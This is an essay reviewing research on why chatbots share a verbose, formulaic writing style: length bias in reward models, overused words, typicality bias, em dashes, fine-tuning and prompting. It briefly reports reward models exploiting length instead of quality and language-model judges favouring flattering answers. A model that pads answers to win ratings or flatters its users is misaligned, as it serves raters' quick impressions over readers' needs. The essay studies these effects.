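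The raters preferred longer answers only slightly, picking them 55.7 percent of the time on the general questions and at most 63.1 percent in any of the sets. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same general question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. The model agreed with only 61.5 percent of the raters' choices, about 6 points better than always picking the longer answer. It seems to have learned the preference for length well because it could learn little else from those choices.

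Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for coming close to a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may have had a length bias. But picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer text and won only 48 percent of the time, so the judges weren't simply favouring length. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty helped. It would have discouraged the model from filling space with repeated sentences, which are far from its starting behaviour, so the model may have added description instead.

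Direct penalties for length often stopped the training from working. Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, worked very well on the technical questions. The new model's answers were shorter than the original model's, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57 percent of the time. On the general questions, however, the reward model trained on balanced data did barely better than chance.

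These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and their results are best read as history. So are the scoreboards of that period, which gave developers another reason to make answers longer. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the score. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

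They corrected the score by fitting a formula to the judge's past decisions:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length difference + question),

where the logistic function turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. Each term is an estimate of how much that factor affects the result. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. After the correction, the same two instructions moved GPT-4 Turbo's score only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The corrected rankings also matched those of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from unnamed models, slightly better than before. The models that lost most places were open ones that had been through RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's taste for length.

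The correction was incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved one model's corrected score between 23 and 29 percent. Chatbot Arena had a similar problem with human voters, and in August 2024 its operators published an analysis that tried to separate the effects of style and substance on the votes.

Companies now have several ways to limit length, though they seldom disclose which they use. *Elongation*, an entry in a practitioner's glossary of model behaviour, describes penalising the model for each token or adjusting the reward for the length of the attempt. It also notes that RLVR can lengthen a model's working, because more working gives more chances to reach the right result. Reward models still need correcting too. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use pairs of answers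 designed to separate content quality from length, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

### Favourite words

A company could accidentally train a chatbot to overuse a word like "intricate" through raters' preferences, even if nobody asks the raters to judge that word. In *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words, including "delve" and "underscore", whose rise in scientific abstracts was probably due to language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training text caused the overuse, so human feedback remained a plausible cause.

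Juzek and Ward tested that suspicion in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They listed words that the assistant version of a small Llama model used more than its base version. Then they had the assistant write many versions of the same scientific abstracts, and chose 30 pairs, with each version about 105 words long, in which one version had many of the listed words and the other had few. They left out versions with the most notorious words, such as "realm", because readers might recognise them. Chatbot companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so they recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. After removing careless responses, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4 percent were for the version with more of the listed words.

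That is a very small preference, and it may not be real. The study's main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its published test compares 52.4 percent with zero instead of 50. The regression's figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split.

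The word that increased most was "nuanced", which the assistant version used about 84 times as often as the base version. Yet when the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", people picked that abstract only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. With a β of 0.2, a 52.4 percent preference would turn an even split into about 62 to 38. Making a rare word 84 times as common would require a β of about 0.02, even if that word accounted for the whole preference. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have learned to notice "nuanced" and dislike it, as seems to have happened with "delve". If so, raters a few years earlier might have liked it, but this experiment can't show whether they did.

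*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) is a later study that covers more models. The researchers had six families of models continue 42,000 medical abstracts, and looked for words that became too common only after the base stage. Suppose a word appears in 10 percent of human passages, 12 percent of the base model's and 20 percent of the assistant's. The assistant's rate is 10 points above the human rate and 8 above the base model's. The word's score is the smaller of these gaps minus the 2 points by which the base model's rate exceeds the human rate, or 6.

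"Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" were among the high scorers. Many of the others were words common in scientific papers, such as "research" and "study", and the researchers conclude that training makes already typical wording more dominant. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, used a similar score and found that most of the assistants had also moved from words of Germanic origin towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance". They cautiously suggest that this is a move towards more prestigious language. They acknowledge that the score can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of the example answers used earlier in post-training.

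Boggia applies the same explanation to "not X but Y", reasoning that if raters' choices can make a word more common, they can do the same for a construction. Boggia presents this as an inference, since none of these word studies tested it.

### A preference for the familiar

Raters may not need to like any particular word for common wording to become more common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that feels familiar, whatever it contains. Besides the liking that can grow with repeated exposure, they cite research in which people judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call this typicality bias, and represent it as

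reward = real quality + α × log(starting probability).

The starting probability is the chance that the base model would produce the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The number α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal chatbot gives a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^γ × exp(real quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

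If α is above zero, γ (gamma) is above 1, and training makes the most likely answers even more likely. Suppose a base model has three equally good ways to open an answer and uses them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.2, γ is 4. Raising each share to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 87, 11 and 2 percent, so the trained model uses the most common opening far more often, although no rater thought it was better.

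To test whether α is above zero, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Those numbers shouldn't be used in the formula unchanged, because the researchers estimated them from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A rater may prefer the more predictable answer because it is clearer or better organised, so some of the measured bias could be good judgment.

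If the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that captures people's choices perfectly will also capture their liking for conventional text. But post-training doesn't always make text more uniform. In the same paper's experiments, models trained on example texts sometimes produced more varied writing than the texts they were meant to match. The chat format is another possible cause of sameness. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the fixed markers that divide a chat into turns can by themselves make a model's answers more alike.

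Typicality bias explains some chatbot habits much better than others. It could explain why "furthermore" spreads through scientific abstracts, or why "one of the most" appeared three times as often in Massaro's machine texts as in the human ones. It is a much weaker explanation for "nuanced", which the base Llama model used less than once in a million words. Raising a small probability to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so this bias alone should have made such a word rarer, unless the word was already likely in the places where it appeared. The same is true of the rare word pairs that Clark and colleagues found in recent models, which they suspect come from training on checkable tasks. Unusual habits need a different explanation, such as raters who like the wording itself.

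Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest getting around the bias by asking for several answers with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those requested one at a time. Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many possible answers. The answers covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities with a plain request and 87.2 percent with one that asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the two requests did about equally well. Either way, the models can still give varied answers, but someone who asks for a single answer rarely sees that variety.

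### Hurried raters

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames the style of R1's fiction on how raters judge. He thinks the model was probably trained on ratings by people with very little preparation. He argues that a small model trained to please such readers will learn shallow tricks that work at a glance. His made-up example, "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", sounds literary for about half a second before the reader realises that it means nothing. A model can produce endless lines like this by memorising 20 or 30 impressive words and pairing concrete things with abstract ones.

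Alexander sees the same process in the Kenyan school examination that Marcus Olang described. Alexander says that pupils with limited English were under pressure to sound clever to examiners whose English was also limited. This is unfair to the examiners, since by Olang's account the marking deliberately rewarded such flourishes. But the comparison requires only a judge who rewards features that are quick to spot, however good anyone's English is.

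Answers to practical questions have such features too. A rater with a minute to compare two answers about counting lines can quickly see which is friendlier, offers more options and calls its command "robust and widely trusted", but would have to open a terminal to find out whether the command counts lines or words. Juzek and Ward similarly suggest that raters skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

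Their experiment can't test this well, because they removed the people it most concerns. Of 400 recruits, they excluded 158 for failing attention checks and another 18 for answering too fast. That is sound practice in a study of word preferences. But if a company's raters hurry as much and the company screens them less strictly, their choices go into the reward model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' study provides some indirect evidence that raters' working conditions matter. Most of its raters had passed a recruitment site's test for AI rating work, so companies might hire people like them. They had to justify every choice in writing, and each judged at most three pairs per study. They usually rejected the padded version and the one full of jargon. The study had no hurried group for comparison, so their care is only one possible reason. They still preferred lists about nine times in ten, so hurry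 is a weak explanation for that preference.

If raters prefer these features because they are rushed, the fault lies in how companies collect ratings, and companies could fix it by paying for more time. If people still like the features after reading carefully, the fault, if there is one, lies in taste. Alexander defines bad taste as overusing easy tricks that nearly everyone enjoys at first but that people tire of after seeing them often. By that definition, a rater who enjoys a flourish once hasn't made a mistake. He also doubts that experienced judges should have the final say, noting that his young daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. Even if a superintelligence found all human art tacky, he doesn't think people should give it up.

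Better raters would probably produce a different house style, but the formula would still make it uniform. Suppose a company hired novelists, and they picked stories with quiet, unresolved endings 65.5 percent of the time. If the chatbot wrote such endings half the time before this training, and β were 0.2, it would write them 96 percent of the time afterwards. Using language models as judges wouldn't obviously help either. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattering answers 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people were about evenly divided.

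It is also unclear whose taste a chatbot should follow. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young and to live in poorer countries, while most of the published complaints about words like "delve" come from richer ones. Nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the raters may have been ahead of a change in the language. Some people have suggested that the words come from the raters' own dialects of English, but nobody has confirmed this. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez ask whether the overuse is a failure of training, since the models may be doing what their raters wanted. That defence works for the choice of habits but not for how often they appear. The raters in the list example picked the paragraph about a third of the time, but the chatbot trained on their choices writes only one in 25 answers as a paragraph.

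## Where the style enters a model and whether it can be removed

If post-training creates the house style, a base model should write without it. Researchers can check this because some companies publish models both before and after post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave both versions the openings of texts written by people and compared their continuations with the original ones.

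### Before and after post-training

The 500 openings came from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces, nearly all written before ChatGPT. The researchers kept only machine continuations within 20 percent of the human continuation's length, so that length couldn't explain any differences.

They first measured how much each continuation overlapped with earlier human writing. For every word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a huge collection of text, nearly all from before 2023. If ℓᵢ is the length of the run that starts at word i, the overlap score for a text of N words is

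(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N.

Suppose the text is "the cat sat quietly" and the collection contains "the cat sat" and "sat quietly" but not "cat sat quietly". The longest matching runs starting at each word have lengths 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the score is 8/4 = 2.

| Genre | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
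| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The order is the same in all five genres. The human scores are probably too high, because the collection includes some sources of the human texts, such as the essay website, so some texts may match themselves. The comparison between the two versions of a model is fairer. Even in that comparison, a low score isn't a fault, since a page of proverbs would score higher than an original sentence.

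The researchers also ran the texts through AI detectors. Pangram, the most accurate one they tested, flagged 9.2 percent of the base models' texts as machine-written and 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' texts. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 2.9 and 84.5 percent. The style didn't depend much on a model's size. Pangram flagged at least 95 percent of the texts from each of 11 post-trained models, the largest of which had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest.

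A detector score measures how closely a text resembles the machine writing the detector can recognise, not whether the text is true, clear or useful. If a detector learned mostly from chatbot answers, it could miss a base model's text that a careful reader would find odd. The overlap scores suggest that base models differ from people, because in every genre the drop from human to base is larger than the drop from base to post-trained. But a detector that recognises chatbots well is a reasonable way to test whether base models already write like chatbots, and these base models mostly didn't.

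Part of the gap came from how the researchers prompted the models. They gave base models an opening to continue, but gave post-trained models a request, such as to write a news article on a given subject beginning with certain words. When they gave both versions of three models only the opening, the detection rate was still higher for the post-trained version, by 51 percentage points for Llama, 31 for Qwen and 90 for Gemma. The chat format therefore seems to bring out only some of the style. This fits the earlier finding by Yun, An and colleagues that the markers dividing a chat into turns can make answers more alike.

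These results are strong evidence against the idea that any language model must write in the house style, but they don't make base models a good alternative. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared 50 sets of continuations, it preferred the post-trained text to the base text about 94 percent of the time for fluency and 97 percent for relevance. One of the researchers, who rated 20 such pairs blind, also scored the post-trained texts higher, by about one point out of five on each measure. Anand and colleagues also weakened the style in many of the post-trained models by altering their internal activations, but this made the text somewhat less fluent and relevant.

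The comparison can't show which part of post-training produces the style, because example answers, preference training, safety rules and formatting conventions all come between the base model and the finished assistant. The models were also fairly small and freely downloadable, and the largest commercial chatbots might differ.

### Training on formatted text

A habit could also begin in the text that a base model learns from and grow stronger later. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes this explanation for the em dash, which many readers treat as a sign of AI. Much technical writing on the web uses Markdown, which marks formatting with symbols, such as a hash sign for a heading or a hyphen for a list item. Freeburg argues that models trained on a lot of Markdown learn to divide text into blocks, with dashes as boundaries, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens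 the habit. In this account, when someone asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullets but keeps em dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation.

To test this, Freeburg asked 12 models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. Four of the models also wrote essays under an explicit ban on em dashes. This table gives their em dashes per 1,000 words.

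| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 used fewer dashes than one of the human writers.

Claude's result fits the explanation badly. Its dashes should have survived when Freeburg asked only for prose without Markdown, but they almost vanished. Where dashes did survive, a simpler explanation is that they aren't formatting, so an instruction to avoid formatting doesn't apply to them.

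The evidence from a base model is weaker still. The base version of a small Llama model used only four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, far below the human average. If Markdown had led the model to use dashes unusually often, it would probably use at least as many as people do. The same base model produced 28 headings, bullets and other formatting elements, compared with 5 from the assistant version. Training on formatted text is therefore a plausible source of the formatting, but not of the dashes.

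Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to disprove. It fits both models that use many dashes and models that use few, because post-training could have strengthened or weakened the habit. A model trained mainly on books or transcripts of speech would be a better test, because the theory predicts that it would use few dashes even before post-training.

The programmer Sean Goedecke has suggested another explanation, that models picked up the dash from digitised 19th-century books. Raters may also think dashes sound educated. Freeburg replies that this wouldn't explain why dashes survive an instruction against formatting when other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, do not. But the experiment counted only dashes and formatting, so it provides no evidence about semicolons.

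The most useful result is the large difference between models. All 12 presumably learned from plenty of Markdown, yet the two Llama assistants used no em dashes. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 used about a seventh as many as the older GPT-4.1. Companies therefore seem able to increase or reduce the habit, wherever it begins.

### Training on one author's books

Further training can also replace the house style in a finished chatbot, which is why the trained readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues changed their minds about machine writing.

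In the first round of that study, the creative writing graduates and the chatbots worked from the same brief. It contained 20 excerpts by the author they had to imitate, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the new passage. The graduates earned $75 for each passage and could take as long as they liked.

The researchers then made a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. Then they fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, to turn each description back into the author's passage. They excluded from this training the original passages that the writers and models would have to imitate.

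Readers judged which of two excerpts was better written and, in separate comparisons, which was closer to the author's style. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the machine's excerpt, and each percentage is the share of choices for that excerpt implied by the ratio.

| Readers | Judgment | Prompted models: odds ratio (share) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
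| Trained writers | Closeness to author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Closeness to author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference on both quality and style. Their new preference on quality was modest, between about 52 and 63 percent once the margin of error is included. Their preference on style was much stronger, but the fine-tuned models had been trained on everything the author had published, while the graduates' brief included only 20 excerpts.

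The two rounds differed in more than fine-tuning. The first used three models and 50 authors, while the second used only GPT-4o and the 30 living authors. The second round included one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so its result rests on 30 pieces of machine writing. Still, the result was fairly consistent, with readers as a whole preferring the machine's writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors.

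Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. GPT-4o had already been through post-training, so its house style wasn't permanent. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81 per author. Imitations weren't better for authors with more published work.

This is much weaker evidence about explanations. Every writer worked from a brief that specified what the passage should contain, so the models didn't have to decide what mattered most to a reader, which critics say chatbots do badly. Nobody checked the excerpts for accuracy, since the scenes were invented. A model fine-tuned on a gifted science writer might pick up the short sentences and everyday comparisons but still explain collisions incorrectly. The study also didn't test whether fine-tuning made the models worse at answering ordinary questions.

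This method also would not solve the problem of sameness if a company used it on one model for everyone, because millions of people would then get the science writer's favourite comparisons instead of ChatGPT's.

The experiment also affected what the graduates thought good writing was. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion study, reports that many of them were shaken to learn that they had preferred machine text. They began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the result. TsviBT's argument about testimony never depended on machine prose being worse, so the blind test doesn't weaken it, even though the graduates turned to this kind of argument only after seeing their results.

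### What developers ask for

Both a company's taste and its raters' taste can shape a chatbot's style. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to avoid purple prose, clichés and excessive hedging. If someone asks for the capital of France, the model should name Paris without first describing the country's history, food and art. OpenAI discourages redundant text because it wastes the reader's time and the money of developers, who generally pay by the token.

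The same document calls for "thorough and detailed responses" and makes Markdown the default format. In one of its examples, someone asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. The reply "probably about 100" breaks the rules if it comes without an explanation. Requiring an explanation seems right, because a reader can't judge an estimate without knowing the assumptions behind it.

In some of the other examples, OpenAI approves habits that critics complain about. One user finds it incredible that planets keep circling the sun. The approved answer agrees that it is remarkable, attributes it to "a delicate balance" between gravity and inertia, and ends by asking whether this makes the user wonder about other parts of astronomy. OpenAI rejects a shorter answer as accurate but detached, and a more gushing one as too fascinated.

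The approved answer's warmth suits a person who has just expressed wonder. But the word "delicate" could mislead them, because a planet that sped up slightly would settle into a slightly different orbit rather than fly off into space. The closing question is also padding for anyone who only wanted the explanation. If OpenAI trains its models to follow examples like this, some of the house style is deliberate.

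The Spec describes what OpenAI wants, but its models may not always comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well they follow it. The Spec covers style along with many other subjects, such as honesty and safety. A model could score well on style by writing the approved answer about orbits, so a high score wouldn't show that readers had understood more.

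OpenAI has admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than an earlier model. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, chief executive Sam Altman responded to complaints that the model's writing was "unwieldy". He explained that the company had put coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) quotes his hope that later versions would be "much better at writing than 4.5 was".

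This fits the suspicion of Clark and colleagues that training on tasks with checkable answers makes prose harder to read, but it doesn't confirm it, because writing could also get worse if fewer people were working on it. Their study included the later GPT-5.6 but not GPT-4.5, so it can't show whether Altman's hope came true.

Anthropic now mentions readability when it describes how its models differ. Its prompting guide lists "writing density" among the changes between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and final reports among the changes in Fable 5.2. The guide gives developers advice on each model but no measurements. Clark and colleagues measured easier sentences in Claude Opus 5.5, which is better evidence that one release can improve on the last.

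### Asking for plain or brief prose

Most people can't retrain a chatbot, but they can ask it to write differently, and this works well for formatting. When Freeburg asked 12 models for flowing prose, 11 dropped all headings, bullets and bold text from their essays. Claude Haiku 3.5 still used some, but its rate fell from 5.4 to 0.9 per 1,000 words.

Asking for fewer em dashes worked less reliably. Under an explicit ban, GPT-4.1 still used about a third as many as it did with no instruction, and half as many when Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays. The wording of the request may have contributed. Anthropic advises developers to say what they want, not what they don't want, for example by asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" without mentioning Markdown. Freeburg's instruction asked for flowing prose, but it banned dashes without saying what to use instead. Nobody seems to have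 tested whether a positive request, such as one for commas and full stops, would work better.

An instruction that improves one model's writing can make another's worse. Anthropic's guide includes a sample instruction that tells Claude to avoid lists unless the items are truly separate or the user asks for one. The guide advises developers to remove or shorten this instruction for Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting, because it can "suppress structure the content needs". For example, someone replacing a boiler part who looks away after step five can find step six more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph.

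Directly asking a model for a shorter answer can also work, though Zhang, Das and Zhang found that it didn't always work with GPT-4o. Developers can lower a model's effort setting, which affects how much it thinks before it answers, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't reliably shorten Claude Opus 5's answers.

Little is known about whether plain or brief prose makes answers less accurate. Freeburg didn't check whether the essays were correct, and Anthropic's guide has no figures on accuracy. But there is good reason to expect less accurate answers to long calculations when a language model has to begin with the answer and has nowhere else to work. A model can do a long calculation by writing out the steps, each of which helps it predict the next. If the answer comes first, the model has to give a number before doing the calculation.

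OpenAI's Spec makes an exception for hard problems when a model can't reason out of sight. Avoiding mistakes then matters more than answering directly, and the reply may look like rough working. Many recent models can reason before they reply, and on Anthropic's newest ones this is always on. These models can do several pages of working and then reply in one line, so a short answer needn't mean less thinking.

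A one-line answer can still leave readers worse off because it gives them no reasoning to check. People in the small study by Friedman and colleagues seemed to miss more errors when the explanation was very short. A request such as "give the answer first, then the main reason" might suit many practical questions better than "be brief", but this is a guess, since none of these studies compared the two.

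### Prose without the telltale signs

People often ask for plainer prose because they don't want it to sound like AI. Removing the signs of machine writing and helping the reader are different goals, though, and a text can achieve either one without the other. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about counting lines with this sentence:

> The wc command isn't just fast — it's remarkably robust.

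An editor who removes the dash, the contrast and the grand adverb might produce "The wc command is fast and robust." Nobody would suspect a machine of writing that, but the reader still doesn't know to type `-l`. Now compare this sentence:

> The wc -l command counts line breaks — so it misses a last line that doesn't end in one.

This sentence has the suspicious em dash, but a reader whose total is one short can learn from it exactly what went wrong. Counting em dashes would rate the two original sentences the same and the editor's version above both.

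Fine-tuning removed the telltale signs from the literary excerpts, and readers also liked them better. Sounding right matters a great deal in fiction. But when someone asks why a line is missing, a dash in the answer is acceptable as long as the answer still explains why.
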